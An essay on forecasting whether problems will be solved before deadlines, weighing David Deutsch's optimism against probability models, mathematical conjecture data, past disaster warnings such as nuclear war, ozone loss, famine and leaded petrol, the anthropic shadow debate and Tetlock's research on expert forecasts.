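A child who developed type 1 diabetes in 1915 usually died within a year or two. In January 1922 doctors in Toronto gave a patient insulin for the first time, and people soon began to live with the disease for decades. The laws of nature were the same in 1915, so the problem was already soluble, but these children died because nobody had solved it yet.

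Deutsch already allows for this objection in chapter 9 of his book. He writes that if people don't yet have enough knowledge, time or wealth to eliminate an evil, either the laws of physics forbid them to eliminate it "in a given time with the available resources" or there is a way to do it within those limits. The laws may therefore permit people to deflect an asteroid that is thirty years away, but not the same asteroid if it arrives tomorrow. He says that no evils are insuperable in the long run, and that the only insuperable ones in the short run are "parochial", which seems to mean that they depend on local and temporary circumstances. An asteroid that arrives tomorrow would be parochial in this sense, even though it could still kill people.

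Deutsch discussed a case like this with Walker. An asteroid might approach from outside the plane in which the planets orbit, and stopping it would take a fleet of nuclear-powered spaceships, which people don't have and might need more than a year to build. He also said that every civilization before the present technological one was destroyed, and that a little more knowledge, for example about hygiene or irrigation, would have saved them. He takes this as a reason to create knowledge faster, but it also means that people have often failed to solve soluble problems in time.

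Deutsch's chapter retells an old story in which a prisoner sentenced to death by a king wins a reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk within a year. The prisoner tells a fellow inmate that a lot can happen in a year. The king might die, the horse might die, "Or the horse might talk!" Deutsch adds that the prisoner might also escape, or learn a conjuring trick that makes the horse seem to talk. He says the list of possibilities is infinite, and even if each one is unlikely, only one has to come true.

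Many unlikely possibilities can add up to a good chance. If the prisoner had twenty independent ways out, each with a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 64%. But an infinite list does not guarantee good odds. If his best idea has a 10% chance, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on forever, the chance that any of them works is only about 19%. The prisoner was right to make the bargain either way, because the alternative was immediate execution. Someone who could have paid a fine instead would have needed to think harder about the odds.

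People with a real alternative sometimes act as if they were in the prisoner's position. *How to Think about Progress*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes a public constantly waiting for the next big technological fix to arrive "in the nick of time", and calls this a leap of faith.

Even when somebody finds a remedy in time, governments may not use it. *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (Deutsch and Rees, 2015) is a debate about what knowledge can do for the future. In it, Martin Rees, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, was optimistic about technology but pessimistic about politics, and warned of possible catastrophes. In *The Energy Challenge*, Rees (2007) recalled guessing in his book *Our Final Century* that civilization had only a 50% chance of reaching 2100 without a disastrous setback.

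Deutsch has an answer to political pessimism. He told Walker that moral and political knowledge shape the future, as well as scientific knowledge. If governments refuse to sign a treaty, he can say that nobody knew how to persuade them. But if every failure to agree counts as a lack of knowledge, he and Rees may not disagree about much, because Rees can accept that the right political knowledge would save civilization and still expect people to acquire it too late.

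### The same chance every year

A simple model shows the effect of a deadline. Suppose people have the same chance of solving a problem each year, and an even chance of solving it within 50 years. The yearly chance is then about 1.4%, and the probability of a solution within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/50), which is 13% for 10 years and 94% for 200 years.

One person can say "we will almost certainly solve this" and another can say "we probably won't solve it in time" while both use the same model with the same numbers. They may not disagree, because only the second statement refers to a deadline.

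Often nobody knows the deadline. Suppose the disaster also has a constant chance of happening each year, with a median wait of 100 years, independent of progress on the solution. Each year the solution is about twice as likely to arrive as the disaster, so it has a two-in-three chance of arriving first. That leaves a one-in-three chance of disaster from a problem that people would have been certain to solve eventually.

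More effort makes the biggest difference when time is short. Doubling the yearly rate of success would raise the chance of a solution within 10 years from 13% to 24%, but the chance within 200 years only from 94% to 99.6%.

The model assumes that the yearly chance of a solution is known and constant, which is odd for problems that nobody understands. Under this assumption, people learn nothing from fifty years of failure, and the chance of a solution in the next ten years is still 13%. But people usually don't know the yearly chance, and they learn something about it from failure. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be fairly easy, with a median solution time of 10 years, or hard, with a median of 200. The chance of a solution within the first ten years is 27%. If fifty years pass without one, the problem is almost certainly hard, and the chance for the next ten years falls to about 5%.

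### Problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes a model for problems whose difficulty is unknown even to within a factor of ten. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and proving or disproving the Goldbach conjecture about expressing even numbers as sums of two primes. He contrasts these with giving every child a laptop, a hard problem whose cost is easy to estimate.

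In the model, a problem's difficulty is the total effort needed to solve it, and any less effort achieves nothing. Cotton-Barratt suggests treating the unknown difficulty as roughly log-uniform, meaning that every tenfold range of effort is equally likely to contain it. If the possible range runs from x to y, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is ln(z/x) / ln(y/x), where ln is the natural logarithm.

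Suppose a problem could take from 1 to 10,000 researcher-years to solve, and is equally likely to take 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, or 1,000 to 10,000. Before anyone starts, there is a 50% chance that 100 researcher-years will be enough.

Suppose that researchers have spent those 100 years and failed. The two lower ranges are then ruled out, and the two upper ones have a 50% chance each. If the researchers double their total effort to 200 researcher-years, their chance of solving the problem is ln 2 / ln 100, or about 15%. This chance depends on the upper limit but no longer on the lower limit of 1. If the difficulty could be as high as a million researcher-years, the chance would be only about 8%.

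One more researcher-year has about a 0.2% chance of solving the problem at this stage. After 1,000 researcher-years of work, the chance would be about 0.04%. So an extra person usually improves the odds more by working on a neglected problem than on one that thousands have worked on, if the two problems have similar ranges of possible difficulty.

In the model, the chance of solving a problem by a deadline also depends on how many people work on it. Ten researchers with ten years left can add 100 researcher-years, which gives them the 15% chance. A hundred researchers could add 1,000 in the same time, for a chance of ln 11 / ln 100, or 52%. A forecaster who says that people will probably miss the deadline should therefore say how many people they expect to work on the problem. But large teams may do less well than this, because some research has to happen in sequence, and the tenth person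 to join is not always as good as the first.

The model gives silly answers near its upper limit. After 5,000 researcher-years without success, the next 5,000 are certain to succeed, because the modeller assumed that the difficulty was at most 10,000. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that some problems will be impossible, and a forecaster can allow for this by reserving some probability for failure. If, after the first 100 researcher-years, there is a 25% chance that even 10,000 will not be enough, the chance that doubling the effort succeeds falls from 15% to 11%. The final doubling, from 5,000 to 10,000, then has a 31% chance of success.

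Cotton-Barratt also describes an alternative, the Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. Under this model, the chance of success from one more unit of work is α/z, where z is the work already spent and α describes how tractable the problem is. Each doubling of effort has the same chance of success, 1 − 2^(−α), no matter how many doublings have already failed. But the model assumes that enough effort would solve the problem, and α is hard to choose. He suggests estimating α from a very broad class of problems that people have solved.

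### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematics provides some data, because mathematicians often record when conjectures are proposed and settled. Asya Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a list that the research group AI Impacts compiled from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. The group used a statistical method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, that also includes open conjectures, so one that is still open after 80 years counts as having lasted at least 80 years.

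The results closely fitted a constant yearly chance, with a half-life of 117 years, which the group rounds to about 100. The table compares this with the invented median of 50 years.

| Time allowed | Solved, if the median is 50 years | Solved, if the median is 117 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 13% | 6% |
| 50 years | 50% | 26% |
| 100 years | 75% | 45% |
| 200 years | 94% | 69% |

The good fit is also consistent with Cotton-Barratt's models, in which a fixed amount of extra work achieves less and less as the total grows. Yearly progress can stay steady despite steeply diminishing returns on each person's work, because there are far more mathematicians now than in 1800. If the total effort ever spent on a conjecture doubles at regular intervals, the Pareto model also gives a constant yearly chance of a solution. For example, if the total doubled every 25 years, a half-life of 117 years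 would mean that each doubling had about a 14% chance of success. The figure of 25 years is invented, so the closeness to Cotton-Barratt's 15% is a coincidence.

The sample could bias the half-life in either direction. Bergal notes that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the half-life too short. Conjectures may also become famous because they are hard, which would make it too long for ordinary problems. Most practical remedies also need more than a proof, which is all it takes to settle a conjecture.

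The rate can also change. In February 2026 a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to answer ten research-level mathematics questions using AI models. Mathematicians had chosen questions that were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the models solved more than half of the questions, with varying amounts of human help. The questions were not famous conjectures, so the results can't be compared directly with the AI Impacts list. Still, a half-life based on centuries of work by unaided people is probably too long for conjectures that are open today.

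### Prediction and prophecy

The philosopher Karl Popper, like Deutsch, would object to most of these calculations. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that no rational method can predict how knowledge will grow, because anyone who could work out a future discovery today would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history.

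Deutsch uses this to distinguish prediction from prophecy. *The Beginning of Infinity*, a Times Higher Education review of his book, explains that a prediction is a rational conclusion from present knowledge. A prophecy claims to know what depends on knowledge that nobody has yet. Noah Zender's *The Unknowable Future* quotes Deutsch as extending the point to "the probability of an outcome", so a forecaster who says "13%" is prophesying as much as one who says "never".

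Deutsch contrasts the future of civilization with Russian roulette. A player can't predict the result but knows the possible results and how likely each one is, whereas Deutsch thinks people don't even know the possible results for civilization. Somebody forecasting the world's energy supply in 1900 could not have included nuclear power, because scientists had only just discovered radioactivity. Even if told that nuclear power was coming, they might have predicted that people would burn much less fossil fuel and that the planet would not warm, but they would not have foreseen the environmental movement that opposed nuclear power.

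Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also shows how hard it is to predict whether a problem will be solved. By September 1994, Wiles had spent about a year trying to repair a gap in his proof and was ready to give up. He took one last look to understand why his method didn't work, and suddenly saw how to fix it. Although nobody was better placed to judge his chances that morning, he would probably have said they were low.

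But one success doesn't show that low odds were wrong, just as the peaceful end of the missile crisis didn't show that Kennedy's odds were wrong. People rarely write books about the mathematicians who felt the same way about a proof and did have to give up.

Popper's argument is also more limited than Deutsch needs. It shows that nobody can state the content of a discovery in advance, but not that nobody can say anything about when it will come. In 1900 nobody could have written down the proofs of the next century, but a reasonable person could have guessed that mathematicians would settle some of the famous conjectures and leave others open. The AI Impacts data suggest that mathematicians have settled conjectures at a fairly regular rate, even though each proof was a surprise.

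Deutsch could reply that such regularity lasts only until something new disturbs it. He told Walker that frequencies are a good guide to probabilities only when people understand the physical process that produces them, and that otherwise they usually mislead. The arrival of AI in mathematics supports him, because someone who relied on the old half-life would now be mistaken. But a forecaster can respond by widening the range of their estimate, which would be better than treating every figure as equally good.

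Deutsch agrees that people have to act before they know how things will turn out. He thinks they should act on their best explanation and ignore what merely might be true. He won't step into fast traffic, for example, because his best explanation is that a car would hit him, even though he might be wrong. But this rule doesn't always work. According to a homeowner's best explanation, her house won't burn down this year, but she still has good reason to insure it. To decide how much to pay, she needs some idea of how likely a fire is.

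In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Walker asked both men whether probabilities make sense for single events such as human extinction. Deutsch said that putting a number on a subjective expectation adds nothing and people should discuss the substance instead. The psychologist Steven Pinker was more sympathetic to numbers, though he allowed that people who are spectacularly ignorant about a question may just be picking them at random. He pointed out that people bet on single events such as elections in prediction markets, and over many bets they make or lose money depending on how good their credences are. Deutsch called these markets a very good thing, but said they reward people who know something others don't, which has nothing to do with their subjective feelings.

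A bet can also show that a person has odds in mind even if they decline to state any. A commenter in the online discussion of Deutsch's talk describes a version of this method. Suppose a sceptic must choose between two tickets. One pays £100 if people solve a certain problem within ten years, and the other pays a smaller sum if they don't. If the smaller sum is £1, the sceptic will probably want the first ticket, and if it is £99, they may want the second. They will switch somewhere in between, and if they switch at £15, they are acting as if the chance of a solution were 15/115, or about 13%.

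This doesn't prove that 13% is a good estimate. A person who is forced to choose may still know nothing about the subject. They may also have no clear preference between the tickets for any sum from £5 to £40, in which case their choices imply only a range of about 5% to 29%. Deutsch is right that a precise figure can make a guess look like knowledge. But that range still excludes many views, including that of someone who makes no other plans because they think a solution is bound to arrive.

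Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity*, admits that predictions about technology and society are notoriously unreliable, but he considers planning without any prediction an extreme view. Refusing to estimate also has consequences. Rees (2019), in *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond*, complains that people and governments "retreat into inaction" because they aren't confident enough in any one scenario to commit to it.

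Suppose a coastal city faces a flood in ten years that will do £100 million of damage unless engineers find a way to prevent it first. A wall built now would cost £20 million and prevent all the damage. If the council only cares about the expected cost, the wall is worth building as long as the chance of engineers finding a solution in time is below 80%. A council that refuses to build because nobody can know the future has acted as if the chance were at least 80%. It doesn't need to know whether the chance is 13% or 30%, because the wall is worth building in either case.

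## What past predictions of disaster show

Many people have predicted disasters since 1945, and we can check how those predictions turned out. Critics of pessimism often argue that most of the predicted disasters didn't happen, and that today's predictions deserve little credence because they resemble the old ones.

If this inductive argument worked, it would achieve more than the charge of hubris, because it would give a low probability of disaster. The charge of hubris only removes one bad reason for the pessimist's confidence and leaves the pessimist to find a better estimate.

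Nielsen came to think nuclear war was likely when he was about fourteen, after reading *The Cold and the Dark*, a book on its aftermath. He now writes that just-in-time safety is scary but has been "wildly successful through history". He also notices that new existential worries replaced the old ones, so the total amount of worry seems to change surprisingly little. Perhaps people worry about the same amount whatever the danger, but they may also deal with the most urgent problem and then start worrying about the next one, which would be sensible.

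### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

Almost forty years without a nuclear war changed Feynman's mind about whether New York's bridges were worth building. That record is much stronger evidence against some forecasts than others. Suppose three people in 1945 had put the annual chance of nuclear war at 20%, 2% and 0.1%. At 20% a year, the chance of forty years without one is about 1 in 7,500, so the record all but refutes that forecast. The chance is 45% at 2% a year and 96% at 0.1%, so the record favours the lowest forecast only slightly over the middle one. Feynman's despair made sense only if the risk was close to 20% a year, because at 2% a bridge has a good chance of decades of use.

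By 2026 the world had gone 81 years without another nuclear attack. The second person should have given that a 19% chance, and the third a 92% chance. Someone who began by thinking their two estimates of the risk equally likely should now give the higher estimate a probability of about 17%. That is a real change, but there is still plenty of reason to worry. Even if the risk were 3.6% a year, there would have been a 5% chance of going 81 years without an attack, and at that rate another attack within the next century would be almost certain.

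Nielsen's other example from the Cold War is the breakup of the eastern bloc, good news that few people expected. In 1976, the French demographer Emmanuel Todd predicted the fall of the Soviet Union, partly because infant mortality there was rising. But the breakup did not remove the nuclear weapons. Nielsen wrote in 2026 that enough warheads remain to destroy every city with more than 100,000 people, and that those who consider the threat over are "confusing a lacuna for a cessation".

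### The ozone layer and acid rain

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Losing much of the ozone layer would be a disaster, because it absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

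Manufacturers disputed the theory that CFCs destroy ozone for years. Then in 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. Nobody had predicted a hole over Antarctica. The theory had left out chemical reactions on the surface of ice clouds that speed up the destruction, so the ozone loss there was worse than predicted.

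In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that required them to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

DuPont's substitutes and the treaty each made the other more likely. The substitutes cost more than CFCs, so few customers would have bought them unless governments restricted CFCs. DuPont had slowed its search for them in the early 1980s, when regulation began to look less likely, and resumed it in 1986. Having substitutes to sell also gave DuPont less reason to fight the treaty, and Nielsen reports that other manufacturers followed its lead. He wonders whether every UN member state would have ratified the treaty if DuPont had strongly opposed it.

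The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency, says countries have phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances, according to Infostart's Hungarian news report *Fény az alagút végén* (2026). But the chemicals stay in the air for decades. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the official 2022 scientific assessment cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

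The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to the US ocean and atmosphere agency, NOAA (*Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026). Meanwhile, the hole has varied greatly from year to year. In its September bulletin, WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to NOAA and NASA measurements reported in *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (The Pulse of NH, 2026). Scientists attribute its size to unusually strong polar winds, and estimate that the hole, at 10.5 million square miles, would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. The article also gives a forecast of recovery by the 2070s, somewhat later than the 2022 assessment's.

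Whether the ozone layer belongs on a list of failed predictions depends on what people predicted. In 2009 the NASA scientist Paul Newman and colleagues modelled a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year, and found that about two-thirds of the world's ozone would be gone by 2065. So someone who said in 1985 that continued CFC use would cause a disaster was probably right, but someone who said that governments would never agree to give CFCs up was wrong. Only the second person was a forecast pessimist, and that mistake supports Nielsen.

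Acid rain is a more mixed case. Power stations that burn coal release sulphur dioxide, which makes rain acidic and kills fish in sensitive lakes. Nielsen says he only partly understands why people stopped worrying about it, but much of the explanation is that governments made companies clean up. In 1990 the United States capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations and let companies trade permits under the cap, and those emissions have since fallen by more than 90%. But some of the warnings were exaggerated. In the early 1980s German scientists and magazines predicted that whole forests would soon die. Most of the forests survived, and researchers later traced some of the damage to drought and pests.

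### Famine, and a bet on five metals

The biologist Paul Ehrlich made the best-known failed prediction. In *The Population Bomb* (1968) he said that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines in countries such as Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia killed millions of people that decade, but not hundreds of millions. The world's population has more than doubled since he wrote, and a much smaller share of people go hungry.

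Ehrlich's reasoning about India fits the charge of hubris well, because he relied on the views of people he had met, who were a poor sample of those who knew about wheat. He wrote that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would be self-sufficient in food by 1971. But the plant breeder Norman Borlaug had been developing high-yielding wheat in Mexico since the 1940s, and India had imported 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966. India's wheat harvest roughly doubled between 1965 and 1971, and by the mid-1970s the country grew about as much grain as it consumed.

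His confidence could have done great harm. He endorsed a proposal for "triage", under which the United States would stop sending food to countries considered beyond help, including India. If the American government had followed this advice, many people might have starved because of a forecast that they would starve anyway.

The economist Julian Simon thought that people would respond to scarcity by finding new supplies and substitutes. In 1980 he offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted and chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each metal at September 1980 prices. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's group would. By September 1990 the world had over 800 million more people, but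 all five metals had fallen in price after adjusting for inflation. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Simon was right about how markets respond to scarcity, but he also had some luck. For example, an international cartel that had been holding up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski reran the bet in 2010 for every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won about six times out of ten. Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy, who admire Simon, reran it in 2020 with prices measured in hours of work and found that Simon would have won about seven times out of ten.

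Both results can be true. If a metal's price rises by 10% after inflation while wages rise by 20%, the metal is more expensive but takes fewer hours of work to buy. Prices in hours of work better measure whether people can afford something, but the two men bet on inflation-adjusted prices. The percentages also look more precise than they are. The periods overlap, so a single boom in metal prices affects ten of them, and only about ten separate decades have passed since 1900.

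The bet between Ehrlich and Simon was about metal prices, which don't measure whether people have enough to eat. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second set of bets, including that a decade later the world would be warmer and the air would contain more carbon dioxide. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on human welfare, such as life expectancy. He would have lost the bets on warming and carbon dioxide, and would probably have won one on life expectancy.

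### Warnings that people ignored

Tetraethyl lead, which stops car engines from "knocking", went on sale in American petrol in 1923. The following year several workers who made it in New Jersey went mad and died. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in 1925 that the greater danger was to the public. He expected lead poisoning to come on so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed.

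A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General studied drivers and garage workers for a few months and found no good reason for a ban on leaded petrol. It said that problems might appear after longer use and called for more research. For the next four decades the lead industry paid for most of that research. The United States began to phase out lead in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. In 2022 the sociologist Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that childhood exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or between two and three points each on average.

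The British factory inspector Lucy Deane warned of the harm from asbestos dust in 1898. In 1930 a government study found that about a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined had scarred lungs. Britain introduced rules on dust the next year but did not ban all asbestos until 1999, and diseases caused by asbestos still kill around 5,000 people there each year.

People who list failed predictions of disaster tend to leave out cases like these, because they don't look like predictions of disaster. Henderson gave no date for a disaster. The harm came slowly, spread over millions of people, and nobody could show that petrol had made a particular child slower at school. Ehrlich did give a date for his famine, so everyone could see that it hadn't happened. A list compiled from memory will therefore overrepresent predictions like Ehrlich's relative to warnings like Henderson's.

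In 2007, Steffen Foss Hansen and colleagues examined 88 alleged false alarms, cases in which someone had claimed that regulators worried about a health or environmental risk for nothing. They judged only four to be clear false alarms, including the American campaign to vaccinate people against swine flu in 1976. In the other cases the risk was often real, or scientists had not settled the question. These figures don't show how often warnings in general are false, because the sample contained only warnings that someone had already called false, and other reviewers might have judged the unsettled cases more harshly. But the result does suggest that people are too quick to call a warning false.

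### When a warning prevents the disaster

A correct warning can look false afterwards because people acted on it. Nielsen thinks this happens regularly. He describes a "safety loop" in which people are better able to respond to a threat the worse they expect it to be. His examples include the Montreal Protocol, the Clean Air Act and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He also says that the response to the threats of nuclear war and climate change has not yet been good enough, and that the loop works badly when people can't agree on the threat or when companies deliberately spread doubt about it.

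But defenders of a failed prediction can always claim that the warning worked, so they need evidence. They can model what would have happened without action, as Newman did for the ozone layer, or look at places that did little or nothing. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that might misread the new date. Some countries, such as Italy, spent far less than the United States and had few serious problems. This suggests that at least some of the American spending was unnecessary, though the less prepared countries also relied on fewer computers and on software that American companies had already fixed.

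The defence that a warning helped prevent the disaster it predicted does little for Ehrlich. Fear of famine did encourage foundations and governments to pay for crop research, but he had said that the famines would come in spite of any emergency programme. He could take credit for the famines not happening only if he had warned that they would come unless people acted.

Self-defeating warnings also weaken the optimist's inductive argument. Suppose ten warnings led to action and none of the ten disasters happened. If people take this as a reason to ignore the eleventh warning, they stop doing what produced the good record. The record is evidence that things usually end well when people take such warnings seriously, but it gives much less evidence about what happens when they don't.

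### Near misses

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. By one crew member's account, the captain thought war might have begun and wanted to prepare a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, talked him out of it. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. The system had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

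Nielsen credits each man with stopping a full-scale nuclear exchange. That may be too strong, since Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, and one torpedo would not necessarily have led the two governments to destroy each other's cities. But 81 years without nuclear war is less reassuring if it nearly broke out twice in that time.

The more likely each incident was to have ended differently, the less reassuring the record is. If 99 out of 100 officers in Petrov's position would have done the same, the system could tolerate a faulty satellite, but if half of them would have reported a real attack, the world was lucky. Two incidents in 81 years, each with a one-in-five chance of causing a war, imply a risk of about 0.5% a year. At one in two the risk would be 1.2%, and at one in a hundred it would be 0.025%. Nobody knows which figure is right. There may also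 have been incidents that are still unknown, since Arkhipov's part in the crisis became widely known only in 2002.

Bromine destroys ozone much more efficiently than the chlorine in CFCs does. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen said that if industry had happened to develop bromine compounds instead of CFCs, the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in all seasons, by the 1970s. Scientists did not yet understand the chemistry, so they could not have warned anyone in time. Crutzen concluded that humanity had been extremely lucky.

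### Disasters that leave no one to record them

People survive a near miss and can learn from it, but nobody would be left to record human extinction. Every record people can examine will therefore show that humanity survived, so it may seem that survival proves nothing.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people underestimate some dangers because they can only look back on a past that humans survived. Suppose a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening during a million years of human evolution, and humans would have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, the eruption would happen on about 500, and humans would survive on about 50 of those. Adding the 500 planets with no eruption leaves 550 with people on them, and only 50 of these, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. People who took 9% as the chance of an eruption would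 underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

If P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance of surviving it, the share of surviving planets with a catastrophe in their past is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). Using that share as the estimate understates the risk by a factor of P divided by the share, or (1 − P + PQ) / Q, which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates based on history when the event would certainly have killed everyone.

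"Anthropic Shadow: Observation Selection Effects and Human Extinction Risks" uses the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of history that we cannot observe. It argues that this shadow affects estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares, where those estimates rely mainly on traces left on Earth. For example, we could never find a crater from a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit Earth in the last million years, because the impact would have left no one to look for it. Astronomers can avoid the problem by counting the asteroids now in space.

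Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had raised a similar worry in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), after some people feared that a particle collider in New York State might destroy the Earth. They argued that life's survival for almost four billion years does not by itself show that such catastrophes are rare, so they looked at when planets form instead. If catastrophes often destroyed large regions of space, most observers would live early in the universe's history, on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, so they concluded that such catastrophes happen less than about once in a billion years.

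In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas replies that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. He argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, even if they could not easily have had different evidence. He accepts that the surviving planets give a biased sample of histories, but says that survival is also evidence that the danger is low, and that the two effects cancel out.

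Suppose, for example, that people initially think the chance of the eruption was equally likely to have been 50% or 10%, and that they would have a 10% chance of surviving it. They would survive 55% of the time if the risk was high and 91% of the time if it was low, so being alive should lower their credence in the high risk from 50% to about 38%. They then check the geological record and find no eruption. This is weak evidence, because survivors would probably find none whether the risk was high or low, so it lowers their credence only to about 36%.

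If the eruption had been harmless, they would have learned nothing from surviving, but the absence of an eruption would have been stronger evidence and would have lowered their credence from 50% to the same 36%. The final answer does not depend on how deadly the eruption is. The people on the 550 planets went wrong by assuming that the frequency in the record equals the true chance, which is a poor method even for harmless events when the record contains at most one eruption.

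*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier essay by Toby Crisford, makes a similar point about an imaginary planet where the colour of the sky depends on past catastrophes. People who see a blue sky have an unusual history, but the colour adds nothing to what they could learn about the danger from the historical record.

Lukas Finnveden questioned Thomas's reply in the online discussion under a post by Rose (2024) about the paper, pointing out that the answer can change if there are many planets. Some philosophers hold that people should reason as if they were a random pick from all the observers who ever exist. Finnveden calculated that, on this view, a second planet raises the final credence in the high risk from about 36% to 38.5% when nobody survives the catastrophe. He didn't think the difference would ever be very large, and he considered the assumption behind it unreasonable. Thomas seems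 to be right unless someone can defend a much stranger rule for choosing which observers to count.

Human survival is evidence for optimism, but its strength depends on how long people have faced the danger. Humans have lived with asteroids and volcanoes for at least 200,000 years. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1 in 14,000 a year, they would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long, so the risk is almost certainly lower. They have lived with nuclear weapons for only 81 years, and with some newer technologies for much less. Something that has never happened may also still be possible. A commenter in the same discussion gives the example of a place where it has never rained. People there should lower their estimate of the chance of rain as the dry spell gets longer, but never to zero.

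### How experts' forecasts did

A list of famous predictions can't show whether pessimists are worse forecasters than optimists, because whoever chose the predictions already knew the results. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem by collecting forecasts before the outcomes were known. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes his study, which began in the 1980s and ran for about two decades. He collected some 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends.

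Most questions had three possible outcomes. For example, a country's defence spending could go up, go down or stay about the same. Tetlock asked the experts about their own specialities and about other regions, then compared the probabilities they gave with what happened. As a group, they did little better than if they had given every outcome the same chance, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends.

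Tetlock also sorted the experts by their outlook. "Boomsters", like Simon, expected human ingenuity to overcome scarcity, and "doomsters", like Ehrlich, expected people to run into natural limits. Their outlook made hardly any difference to their accuracy, but the way they thought did. Borrowing an image from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called experts who explained everything with one big idea "hedgehogs", and those who drew on many ideas and often changed their minds "foxes". The foxes were more accurate, and the hedgehogs did particularly badly on long-range forecasts in their own field.

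Part of the experts' problem was extreme confidence. About 15% of the things they said had no chance of happening did happen, and roughly a quarter of the things they called certain did not. A common way to score forecasts is to square the gap between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 100% about things that happen 75% of the time scores 0.25 on average, but would have scored 0.19 by saying 75%. Overconfidence makes their score a third worse, even though they favor the more likely outcome each time.

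Tetlock's study supports part of the charge of hubris, because it found that many experts, like Ehrlich, were much too sure of themselves. But it doesn't support the idea that pessimists are especially prone to hubris, since equally confident boomsters were no more accurate than doomsters.

The study also gives a reason to treat near misses with care. Experts who had been confidently wrong often said they had almost been right. For example, some who had expected hardliners to take back control of the Soviet Union pointed out that the coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded. Experts were much less inclined to say that their correct forecasts had almost been wrong. A pessimist who cites Petrov may also be defending a failed forecast, although that doesn't make the incident any less alarming.

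Most of Tetlock's questions were about ordinary political and economic changes within a few years. Someone who can't predict a country's defence spending probably can't predict the end of civilization either, but the study doesn't show whether people overestimate or underestimate the chance of such disasters.

### Is there a base rate?

These cases differ too much for a single percentage.

| Warning | Did people act on it? | Result so far |
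|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | In part | No nuclear attack since 1945, but the weapons remain |
| Mass famine in the 1970s | Yes, by improving crops | Far fewer deaths than Ehrlich predicted |
| Loss of the ozone layer | Yes | Slow recovery |
| Acid rain | Yes | Damage to lakes, but most forests survived |
| Leaded petrol | Not for about fifty years | The harm occurred |
| Asbestos | Slowly and in part | The harm occurred |

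Of the six warnings, only the one about famine was plainly wrong in its best-known form. But these cases can't show what share of warnings are sound, because writers on both sides picked them to make a point. To estimate that share, someone would have to collect every warning published in, say, 1970, record the outcomes predicted with and without action, and check them all.

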